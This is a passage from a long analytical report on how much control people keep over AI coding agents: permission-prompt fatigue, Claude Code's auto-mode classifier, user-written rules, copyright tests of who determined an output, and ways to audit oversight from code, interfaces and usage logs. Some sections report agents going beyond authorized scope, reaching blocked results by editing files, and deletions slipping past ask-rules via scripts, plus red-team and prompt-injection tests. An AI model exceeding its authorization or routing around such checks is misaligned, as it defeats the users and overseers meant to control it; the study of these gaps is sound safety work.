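Anthropic does not report how often harmless commands were blocked in this study, and a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's separate test on its employees' tool calls suggests that the classifier rarely blocks harmless actions, but that test used an earlier version of it.

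These limits make 13.6 percent a poor estimate for a careful specialist working on a familiar system, but they are unlikely to explain the 75-percentage-point gap between the testers and the classifier.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. It says that most of the approved commands are probably safe, but that the rate is high enough to suggest many people click by reflex.

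The approval rate alone cannot support this conclusion. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses that one and approves the other 999, for an approval rate of 99.9 percent. Someone who approves every prompt without reading it has a rate of 100 percent. The two rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points, and both are higher than the rate for Claude Code's users.

A lower approval rate would not prove that users were careful, either. At 97 percent, users refuse 30 prompts in 1,000, so if only one of the 1,000 is dangerous, at least 29 of the refusals are of harmless commands. A user who refused 3 percent of prompts at random would have the same approval rate but catch only 3 percent of the dangerous commands. The study of testers is more informative because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

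Independent survey evidence supports the claim that many people pay little attention to permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about how they handle permission requests from agents. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 21 percent said they approve by default, and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so practitioners may be less careful than these figures suggest.

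Developers who carefully review the code that agents write do not seem much less likely to approve agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. This is a problem because some actions, such as reading a password file, leave no trace in the code the developer later reviews.

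Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who knew of none (70 percent versus 43 percent). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot establish the cause, but it gives little reason to expect that publicizing accidents will make people read prompts.

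In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked reviewers' behaviour over time instead of asking them about it, using 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code changes proposed by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

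Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved. If it did, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and would have found less to comment on. Code review is also slower and more deliberate than answering a permission prompt.

### Reviewing a plan or a step

Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of requests for permission to take a single action. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes down what it intends to do. The user can approve the plan and let the agent carry it out in auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or tell the agent to keep planning. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.

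A plan is easier to judge than a command. In a plan for the retailer's cleanup, the agent might explain in plain words how it will identify duplicates, and a director who cannot read SQL could object that some customers have no email address. Objecting at this stage also wastes little work, because the agent has not yet done the cleanup.

But the rejections may have little to do with safety. A user who picks "keep planning" may want a simpler design or an extra test. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers said they intervene because an agent has misunderstood the task, 54 percent because its approach is wrong or too complicated, and only 34 percent because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Anthropic could measure how well people catch dangerous plans by planting a harmful step in some plans, but its study tested only permission prompts.

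Reviewing a plan is mostly goal-setting control, and a sensible plan can still lead to a bad command, such as the retailer's DELETE. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products, such as the coding agent Devin, where the user approves the plan instead of each step. Someone or something still has to check that the commands match the plan.

### What the prompt shows

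Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*. That is often too little information to judge the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports that paper examines. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

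*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much better people review an agent's requests when they have more information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so reviewers can spot the violation only if they know how the agent made the file.

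The experiment had 80 volunteers, who each judged six unsafe and six harmless requests. Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
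| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance.

Even with the least informative prompt, these volunteers refused 45 percent of unsafe requests, more than three times the 13.6 percent rate of Anthropic's testers. Their job was easier in some ways, since reviewing was their only task, they made just 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe. The comparison still suggests that the testers' rate is not a fixed limit on human ability.

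More informative prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes, so a company that wants this level of attention has to show prompts less often.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual and auto mode in real use, looking at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4 percent of the flagged auto mode sessions.

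These percentages depend on which sessions the safety system flags. Suppose one session in 10,000 causes serious harm in each mode, and the system always flags it. If the system also flags 15 harmless manual sessions and 41 harmless auto sessions in every 10,000, then serious harm occurs in 1 of 16 flagged manual sessions (6.3 percent) and 1 of 42 flagged auto sessions (2.4 percent), even though the two modes are equally safe.

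There is no evidence that this happened, but the published figures cannot rule it out. Users also chose their mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. A stronger study would assign the mode at random and count harm across all sessions.

### Outside tests and a critic

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable independent result. In April, the researchers tested an early version of auto mode on 128 tasks they had written, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

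Many of the actions never reached the classifier, which was part of the problem. About 37 percent of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. When an agent lacked the expected command for a cleanup, it often got the same result by editing a file. Of the actions the classifier did evaluate, it still missed 70 percent of the unauthorized ones and blocked 32 percent of the authorized ones.

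Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so their result does not contradict Anthropic's much lower miss rates. But people often make ambiguous requests. "Remove the duplicates," for example, has a clear aim but an unclear scope. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, but it still doesn't check most edits in the project folder.

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so this result is mostly evidence about the models and only weak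 evidence of what the classifier adds.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) comments on Anthropic's announcement of the same name. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he points out that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. He worries, for example, about a project whose instructions include installing a malicious package before running the tests. The installation command would look routine to a classifier and to most people. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

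### Approval by a classifier

Auto mode removes step approval from most of a session, because the classifier can approve actions that no person has seen. The user keeps activation control and can still set goals and limits. The classifier is meant to enforce those limits, so it is part of how goal-setting control works.

Users can state limits in ordinary language. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier is supposed to block deployments until the user lifts the restriction. It finds such limits by rereading the conversation, so compaction can erase them, as it erased Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

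Permission has to be specific. Force-pushing overwrites a project's shared history, and "You can force-push" does not clear a block on it because the user has not named the branch. The classifier does not always apply this standard. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to force-push.

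Anthropic wrote much of the policy, including the classifier's fixed instructions and a long default list of blocked actions, such as mass deletion in cloud storage and changes to live systems. Users and administrators can adjust parts of the policy, but when a user never opens the settings, they choose the task while Anthropic decides most of what counts as too dangerous.

People may also be reluctant to make rules when a product invites them to. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

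One group approved or refused every action, and blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach. A second group decided only on actions that a model referred to them, and blocked 53.9 percent. The third group first wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and blocked about 40 percent.

The rules themselves allowed few unauthorized actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the action came up, and then approved two-thirds of the unauthorized actions they were asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unauthorized actions that went ahead in this group. Yan's standard is strict, though, since it counts a phone call to confirm a flight as one of the seven unauthorized actions, and most people in every group were happy to allow that call.

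In the second group, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them. Claude Code normally sends a blocked action back to the agent, so the action does not happen unless the user steps in to allow it. After three blocks in a row, however, it returns to manual approval, and the user makes the next decision. The second group's results suggest that the user may be the weaker reviewer. Users might pay more attention to a prompt that follows several blocks than to a routine one, but Anthropic's study did not test this.

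A classifier is easier to test than a person. The retailer could test it on thousands of faulty commands, while a person might tire or become suspicious. The results would apply only to the version tested, and Anthropic has already moved the classifier from one model to another. They would also measure only how well the classifier enforces limits. A log of its approvals would not show that a person had reviewed any of the commands.

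The retailer can use different methods for different actions. An ask-rule forces a prompt even in auto mode, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The operator could leave routine commands to the classifier and see a prompt only when the agent tries to change the customer database. Fewer prompts would reduce fatigue, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on, so the prompt should also list the records at risk. Ask-rules match a command as written, so an agent could delete records without a prompt by putting the deletion in a script, unless its database account lacks permission to delete.

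## The US Copyright Office's test of who determined an output

An operator who approves an agent's command decides whether it runs, but the agent has already decided what it contains. It is hard to tell afterwards who decided the content, which is called output determination, because a finished picture or program can look the same either way. The US Copyright Office has to judge this for each work. American copyright protects only what a human created, so applicants who used AI must exclude any substantial part that the AI produced. The Office examines about half a million applications a year and has registered thousands of works made with AI, according to its court filing *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

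Copyright covers expression, such as the wording of a program or the composition of a picture, but not ideas or methods, so the retailer's director could decide exactly what a program does without being its author. The Office's reasoning about who made which decisions still applies to agents.

### Why prompts are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output, at least with the technology then generally available.

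The Office reasons partly from cases about people who hired others. In these cases, the person giving instructions has a weaker claim to authorship when the hired party has more to decide. In a 1989 case, a company's representative told programmers which tasks their software should perform and how it should sort data. The court held that she was not an author because she only described what the company wanted and wrote none of the code. In a 1991 case, a man had a printer combine a collection of maps. He could be the author because his directions were so specific that the printer only had to transcribe them.

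By this standard, an image generator determines much of its output. The Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and added a long list of photographic terms. Gemini produced the cat but left out the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. It also filled in the cat's breed, pose and expression, which the Office had not specified, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

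Revising a prompt hundreds of times does not change the Office's view. It compares each attempt to rolling dice again, which gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over any of them. The effort of revising does not count either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that copyright depends on originality, not hard work.

The Office may change its mind if future systems give users more control. Edward Lee suspects it will become more willing to register AI-generated works as the tools improve (*Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI-generated works*, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). Lee is a law professor who later filed a brief supporting one rejected applicant. But some systems rewrite a user's prompt before acting on it, and the Office thinks more of this could reduce users' control.

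### What a person can contribute

People can give an AI system their own work to modify. The artist Kris Kashtanova gave an image generator a drawing of a face with roses and asked for a realistic picture of a young cyborg woman. The Office registered the result, *Rose Enigma*, but only for the parts of the drawing that were still clearly visible. It refused to register *Suryast*, a photograph that an AI system had repainted in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the result did not clearly show the applicant's own work.

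Copyright can also cover a person's creative arrangement of AI material. Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* combines their own text with pictures from Midjourney, an image generator. The registration covers the text and the arrangement of words and pictures on each page, but not the individual pictures. Similarly, if someone changes an AI-generated picture creatively enough, copyright protects the changes but not the original picture.

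### Two pictures with opposite results

Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney in 2022, and it won an art prize at a state fair. Allen told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced four images each time. He picked one, asked for variations on it and accepted one of those. He then touched it up in Photoshop and increased its resolution with other software.

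Allen's application did not mention AI, but the Office learned he had used it because the picture had attracted national press coverage. He described his prompts in general terms but refused to disclose them, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick. An examiner accepted that Allen had added his own creative work after Midjourney finished, and offered to consider registering that work if he excluded the rest. Allen wanted to register the whole picture, so the Office refused.

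*A Single Piece of American Cheese* took much less work. Kent Keirsey, chief executive of the image software company Invoke, started with an AI-generated picture and changed it by inpainting, which means marking part of a picture for the AI to redraw. Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025) reports that the changes took about ten minutes. The Office rejected the application in August 2024 but registered the picture on 30 January 2025. Invoke claimed copyright only in the selection and arrangement of the redrawn parts, not in the parts themselves.

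Invoke's narrower claim explains much of the difference, and the Office says Allen could probably have registered his picture if he had limited his claim. But the two methods also give a person different amounts of control. Allen's 624 prompts produced at least 2,496 images. Choosing one of them provides less information than answering twelve yes-or-no questions, which can distinguish 4,096 possibilities.

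Now suppose someone divides a picture into 20 regions and uses inpainting to choose one of four versions of each, while the rest of the picture stays fixed. The AI generates only 80 pieces, but the person can combine them in 4²⁰ ways, or about a trillion. Choices accumulate because inpainting keeps the earlier ones, whereas a new attempt replaces the whole picture.

This count excludes the decisions Allen made in wording his prompts, and the Office does not use such a number. However, it generally refuses to register an arrangement of only two or three elements.

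### Where the court cases stand

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture that he said a machine had created alone. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that an author must be human. That ruling stands because the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*), although Mondaq's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes that this does not resolve every question about AI-generated content. Thaler claimed no part in making the picture, so his case reveals little about how much human control is enough for copyright.

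*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises that question directly. In August 2025, Allen asked a federal court in Colorado to overturn the refusal, and in January 2026 the Office asked the court to uphold it. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* and the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* both track the case, and neither lists a ruling.

The court may rule narrowly. It could find that the evidence reasonably supports the Office's conclusion without itself deciding how much Allen controlled. The Office argues that if Allen wins, the court can order it to reconsider the application but not to register the picture.

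### Chance and choice

Allen argues that luck has never prevented copyright. A wildlife photographer with a stationary camera does not decide when an animal walks into the frame, and Jackson Pollock did not decide where every drop of paint would land. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a person should count as the author of an output if their prompt is detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception.

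Others see repeated prompting as a form of control. One group compared a user who keeps prompting until the output is right to a painter who keeps adding paint to a canvas until it matches their vision. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court held that a man was the author of an AI-generated image after he had chosen more than 150 prompts and made further adjustments.

The Office replies that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out these choices with his own body. A photographer chooses the angle, location, speed and exposure. Chance operates within limits the artist has set. The Office does not think a user who picks a finished image has set comparable limits. The law professor Daniel Gervais says that a shopper who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset does not become its author by finding one in a gallery.

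Gervais's analogy fits someone who accepts the first suitable picture better than someone who learns from each result, because the paintings in a gallery do not change in response to what a visitor wants. Better evidence for the Office is Midjourney's documentation, which stated that the system would randomize anything users left out. Allen's prompts might still have fixed more of the picture than the Office believes, but nobody can check this while he keeps them secret.

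The comparison with dice is becoming dated. The Office acknowledges that Allen's case does not concern newer models, released in early 2025, that can edit an existing image by following instructions in plain English. Each instruction can build on the last, as in inpainting.

### The same instruction, twenty times

The Office's second run of the cat prompt suggests that output determination can be measured by giving a system the same instruction several times and comparing the results. The Office's court filing includes a larger example, twelve images that Midjourney produced for the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". Each shows a green ceramic owl-shaped pitcher, but the exact shape, shade of green and eye colour differ. Neither the prompt nor any consistent tendency of the model fixed these details.

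A feature that stays the same is harder to interpret, because it may come from the instruction or from the model's habits. If all twelve owls had faced left, the user would not have decided this, because the prompt did not mention it. The tester can distinguish the two causes by changing the instruction and checking whether the feature changes too.

Suppose the retailer gives its agent 20 fresh copies of the customer database, each time with the instruction "remove the duplicates". The tester then changes one part of the instruction and runs the agent on 20 more copies. The results might look like this:

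| Feature | Original instruction | Changed instruction | What fixed the original result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated records disappear | In 20 runs | "List the duplicates but remove nothing": in 0 runs | The instruction |
| The oldest record survives | In 20 runs | "Keep the newest record": the newest survives in 20 | The model's habit, which the director can override |
| The first of two phone numbers survives | In 11 runs | "Keep the mobile number": it survives in 20 | Neither |
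| Customers with no email address disappear | In 20 runs | "Keep everyone with no email address": some still disappear in 6 | The model's habit, which the director can override only some of the time |

If the director happened to want the oldest record kept, the agent would have satisfied them in every run even though they had decided nothing. Adding "keep the oldest record" to the instruction would not change the result. Only the opposite instruction would show that the director can control this choice.

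An instruction can also influence the output without controlling it. Midjourney's documentation warned that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The tester therefore has to check that the result changes in the way the new instruction specifies. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning should not change the result. If "delete repeated customers" and "remove the duplicates" remove different customers, the director is unknowingly affecting which customers are kept.

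Identical results can be misleading too. Some image generators let users set a seed, a number that starts the generation process, and return nearly the same image whenever the user repeats the prompt with the same seed. This does not mean that the user chose what the image contains. Where an agent has a similar setting, the tester should vary it between runs. Results can also match because the database allows only one answer, for example when both records contain the same phone number.

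Twenty runs can reveal large variations but may miss rare ones. A feature that appears in all 20 could still be absent from up to about 14 percent of future runs, by the same calculation as for Utah's prescriptions.

The measurement gives a clear result when a person has determined the output. Suppose a clerk lists the exact records to delete and the agent only carries out the deletions, like the printer with the maps. All 20 runs should delete the same records, and replacing one record on the list with another should change only that deletion.

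### A program the agent writes

Suppose the director instead asks the agent for a program that looks for duplicates every night. Ten runs would probably produce ten different programs, with different names and the steps in a different order. The Office cites a study of this kind of variation in ChatGPT's code. These differences in wording matter for copyright, but the retailer cares more about what the programs do.

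The tester can run all ten programs on the same test data and compare their lists of duplicates. Perhaps the lists differ only on relatives who share an email address, whom six programs treat as one customer and four as two. The director has determined neither the text of the programs nor how they treat these relatives.

The director could add one sentence saying how to treat relatives. They could also supply 200 pairs of records, each marked "same customer" or "different customers", and require the program to classify all of them correctly. Like Kashtanova's drawing, the pairs are human work that someone can look for in the result. If a new program passes all 200, the director has determined its behaviour on those pairs, but the agent has still chosen the code.

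### Accepting code and changing it

Before the nightly program goes into use, a programmer at the retailer has to merge it, or add it to the company's main body of code. Merging the agent's draft unchanged makes someone answerable for it, but the programmer has only accepted the output, not determined it. The Office likewise treats picking a finished image as accepting an output rather than determining it.

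Approval rates do not show how much of an agent's output people change, because an approval counts the same whether the reviewer accepted the first draft or had half of it rewritten. The code reviewers Yu and colleagues studied wrote fewer comments over time, so they may have had less influence on the code they accepted. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed reported correcting agents that had misunderstood a task, but their answers do not show how much of the final code came from these corrections.

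The retailer could measure this by running the agent's first draft and the version that the programmer merges on the same copy of the database, then checking which records they treat differently. Counting changed lines would not be enough. If the draft contains the faulty DELETE command, adding `AND email IS NOT NULL` to the end changes one line and saves 3,999 customers' records, whereas renaming every variable in the program might change hundreds of lines without affecting any customers.

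A person may still have determined much of a draft that nobody edits, if the director's instructions and 200 examples had already settled how it should behave. Repeated runs can show this, while comparing drafts shows what changed afterwards. The retailer also has to record who made each change, because a second agent could have edited the draft before the programmer merged it.

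## Measuring human control from code, interfaces and usage records

The retailer can compare drafts and repeat runs because it owns the database and the logs. An outsider, such as an insurer, a regulator or a customer whose record has vanished, usually has less to work with. They may be able to read the agent's code, try its interface, study figures on how people use it, or check a log of approvals. Each source reveals something different:

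| Source | Presence | Exercise | Effect | Who can use it without the developer's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code or workflow file | Yes, for controls written into it | No | No | Anyone, if the file is public |
| Interface | Yes, for controls that users can see | No | Partly, for example by pressing stop during a test run | Anyone with an account |
| Usage records | Partly | Yes | Rarely | Almost nobody, although a company can study its own staff's records |
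| Signed approval log | Yes | Yes, for each signed approval | No | An auditor, if the company using the agent hands over the log |

### Reading an agent's code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assessed agents by reading the code that connects a model to its tools, without running the agents. This costs less than testing an agent and cannot trigger a harmful action. Three researchers rated the autonomy of ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for agents. They scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how it involves people, and how well people can observe it.

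The main clue to human involvement was an AutoGen setting called `human_input_mode`. An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, while one set to "never" doesn't wait for anyone once it has started. The researchers rated seven of the ten applications as never consulting the user, two as always doing so and one as in between.

Five of the seven agents that never consulted anyone could also run any code, with access to the internet and the machine they ran on. These ratings are more informative together than separately, because an agent that never consults anyone is much less worrying if it can only talk.

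Even when the setting is "always", the agent can carry on without an answer after a delay if the developer has also configured an automatic reply. The user then has a veto, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but an inspector who checks only the "always" setting will mistake it for step approval.

The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but lowest, at 0.30, for the actions agents could take, partly because developers can add their own tools or other frameworks.

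Applications with several agents are also hard to score. Cihon and colleagues describe two, Dream Team and GraphRAG, in which one agent involves a person but the agents that carry out the work do not. They rated Dream Team as never consulting the user and GraphRAG as always doing so. The person may matter more in GraphRAG, but the study's scoring guide puts mixed settings in the middle category.

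Anyone can repeat this inspection on open-source code. For a commercial product, the inspector needs the developer's permission and some assurance that the company runs the code they read. In either case, they learn only that a control is present, not how anyone uses it.

### Tracing a model's output to an action

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) applied a similar idea to 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform where people build automations by connecting boxes on a screen. One box might receive an email, the next might have a language model write a reply, and a third might send it. n8n stores each workflow as a file that lists the boxes and their connections, so a program can trace where the model's output goes.

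The researchers' program started at each language model and followed the connections for up to six steps, looking for an action that reached an outside service. It then checked what lay between the two:

| What the program found | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The output reaches an action directly | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| The output passes through a logic gate first | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| The output passes through human approval first | 167 | 2.8% |
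| The output reaches no outside action | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| The program could not trace the model's output | 372 | 6.2% |

Only about 4 percent of the 4,268 workflows whose output could reach an outside action had a human approval step before that action. The figure was 36 percent in the collection of coding-agent loops described earlier, but the two studies used different definitions and examined different kinds of work.

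A logic gate often cannot replace a person. Logic gates include any step that sorts, checks or reformats the output, even one that only confirms the text is in the right format. If the retailer built its cleanup in n8n, it might add a gate that runs the DELETE command only when the model has found at least one duplicate. The faulty command would still pass, because the gate checks only whether the model found a duplicate.

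The 2.8 percent figure could be too high or too low. The program labelled a workflow as human-approved if any path included an approval, so a workflow with one approved action and five unapproved ones would count. But it recognized approval steps only from specific box types and phrases such as "wait for approval", so it may have missed unusual designs. It could also miss approval that happens outside the workflow. For example, one template writes replies to emails and saves them as drafts for a person to send.

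Tang and colleagues checked 200 workflows by hand and report that the program had traced the paths through them correctly. But a random sample of that size would contain only five or six workflows with human approval, too few to show how reliably the program finds such workflows.

The templates are also examples for other people to adapt. A company might add or remove an approval step before using a template. The study therefore measures what template authors included, which still matters because many users will keep the original design. Cihon and colleagues found that most developers consistently used AutoGen's default settings for human oversight.

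Some of the n8n designs handle approval well. In one template, a language model improves a text and sends it to a reviewer by Slack or email. The workflow publishes the text only if the reviewer approves it, and refers it to a manager if nobody answers in time. An inspector can establish from the workflow file alone that silence does not count as consent.

### Controls on the screen

A control in the code is of little use to someone who cannot find it. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined the interfaces of 22 agent systems from research papers, product releases and open-source projects. All 22 were publicly available and interactive, worked in several steps, and could use tools or take actions. Three of the researchers divided up the systems and looked for recurring designs. They arrived at six:

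- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- ways to interrupt the agent or take over its work
- a "watch mode", in which the user must supervise the agent directly while it handles sensitive material such as email or bank accounts
- rules that the user can write, including rules about when the agent must ask for approval
- a memory that the user can inspect and edit
- a display showing that the agent is working in a sandbox, and whether the sandbox is still intact

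In the second design, interrupting the agent is activation control, but a user who takes over can also finish the step themselves and so decide what it produces. User-written rules combine goal-setting control with step approval. Watch mode is harder to classify because it requires a person to be present without giving them a specific decision to make. According to the study, that person may also stop paying attention.

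Visible reasoning helps a user only if it reflects what the agent is doing. It may also be becoming weaker evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch an agent misbehaving, based on its actions and written reasoning, are weakening.

Feng and colleagues want governments to regulate these designs. Several countries already require a one-click unsubscribe button in marketing emails, so companies have to build a working unsubscribe system behind it. A law requiring a takeover button on agents might work the same way. Developers already have commercial reasons to offer many of these controls, but they could remove them if tests showed users preferred fewer interruptions. The researchers would therefore start by regulating the controls that developers have least reason to offer, such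 as a warning that a sandbox may have failed.

European privacy law also led to a wave of consent pop-ups, and some companies designed theirs to steer people towards accepting. A law that required approval prompts could similarly produce prompts with a large "approve" button and a small "refuse" link. Feng and colleagues recommend testing how any required design affects real users and preparing outside evaluators to check that it works.

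An evaluator would need only an account and a harmless task, such as renaming 500 test files, to check that an agent's stop button works. The test would not show whether ordinary users notice when they should press the button.

### What usage records add

Only records of real use can show how often people intervene. The companies that run agents hold most of these records, and Anthropic has published several analyses of its own records. One of these, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when users still had to approve actions by default.

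Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but the figures also fit a simpler explanation. Users who approve each action can redirect the agent by refusing one, while users who have switched off approval prompts have to interrupt it. Longer turns also leave more time to interrupt, so if experienced users let turns run about 1.8 times as long, the interruption rate would rise from 5 to 9 percent even if they were no more watchful.

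Most interruptions don't look like safety checks either. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). None of the five common reasons Anthropic lists is preventing harm, although some of the corrections may have prevented it.

The median unattended turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Turn length is a poor measure of human control, because a faster model shortens a turn without giving the user any more say. A 45-minute turn that only reads files is also less risky than a one-second turn that deletes a database.

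Anthropic's employees intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes, or because they were checking less carefully. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would have to count the mistakes that nobody stopped.

Anthropic uses these findings to argue that governments should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require human approval of every action. The usage figures show that many experienced users dislike constant approval, but not that they are as safe without it. Anthropic's later study of paid testers supports the argument better, because it found that people refused few dangerous commands.

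### When a model does the grading

Software can easily count interruptions, but deciding who was in charge of a conversation takes judgement. Researchers have a language model grade the conversations because people can't read millions of them.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains the procedure. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, and Claude reads each conversation in the sample and answers them. Software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions and groups similar answers to open questions, and Claude writes a description of each group. Researchers see only the totals and descriptions, which protects users' privacy but prevents anyone from checking Claude's answers against the conversations.

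Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used this system to study 249,834 conversations on the Claude.ai website from two weeks in April and May 2026. For each conversation, Claude chose a level on the Human Agency Scale, or answered that none applied. The definitions it received were brief:

| Level | Label | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | AI handles alone | The AI handles the task entirely on its own |
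| H2 | Minimal human input | The AI needs minimal human input to perform at its best |
| H3 | Equal partnership | The AI and the human together do better than either alone |
| H4 | Human leads, AI assists | The AI needs human input to complete the task successfully |
| H5 | Complete human involvement | The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement |

Claude graded 72 percent of the conversations as H4 and 18 percent as H1 or H2. These low levels were most common when people asked for presentations (59 percent) and least common when they asked for personal medical guidance (5 percent) or help with faulty hardware (4 percent).

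The label for H4 describes who leads, but a conversation fits its definition if the AI needs human input. A patient has to tell Claude their symptoms before it can suggest a cause, so their conversation fits H4, even though Claude may have supplied all the medical judgement and the patient may have followed its advice without question. The autonomy test in which an examiner gradually increases the help an agent receives has the same flaw, because an agent can need a person's help without that person being in control.

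What users did with Claude's answers is a separate measure that comes closer to output determination. In conversations about high-stakes tasks, users substantially adapted the output in 52 percent of cases and used it unchanged in 13 percent. For the least important tasks, the shares were 46 and 21 percent. Users may also have made edits after leaving the website, which Claude had no access to.

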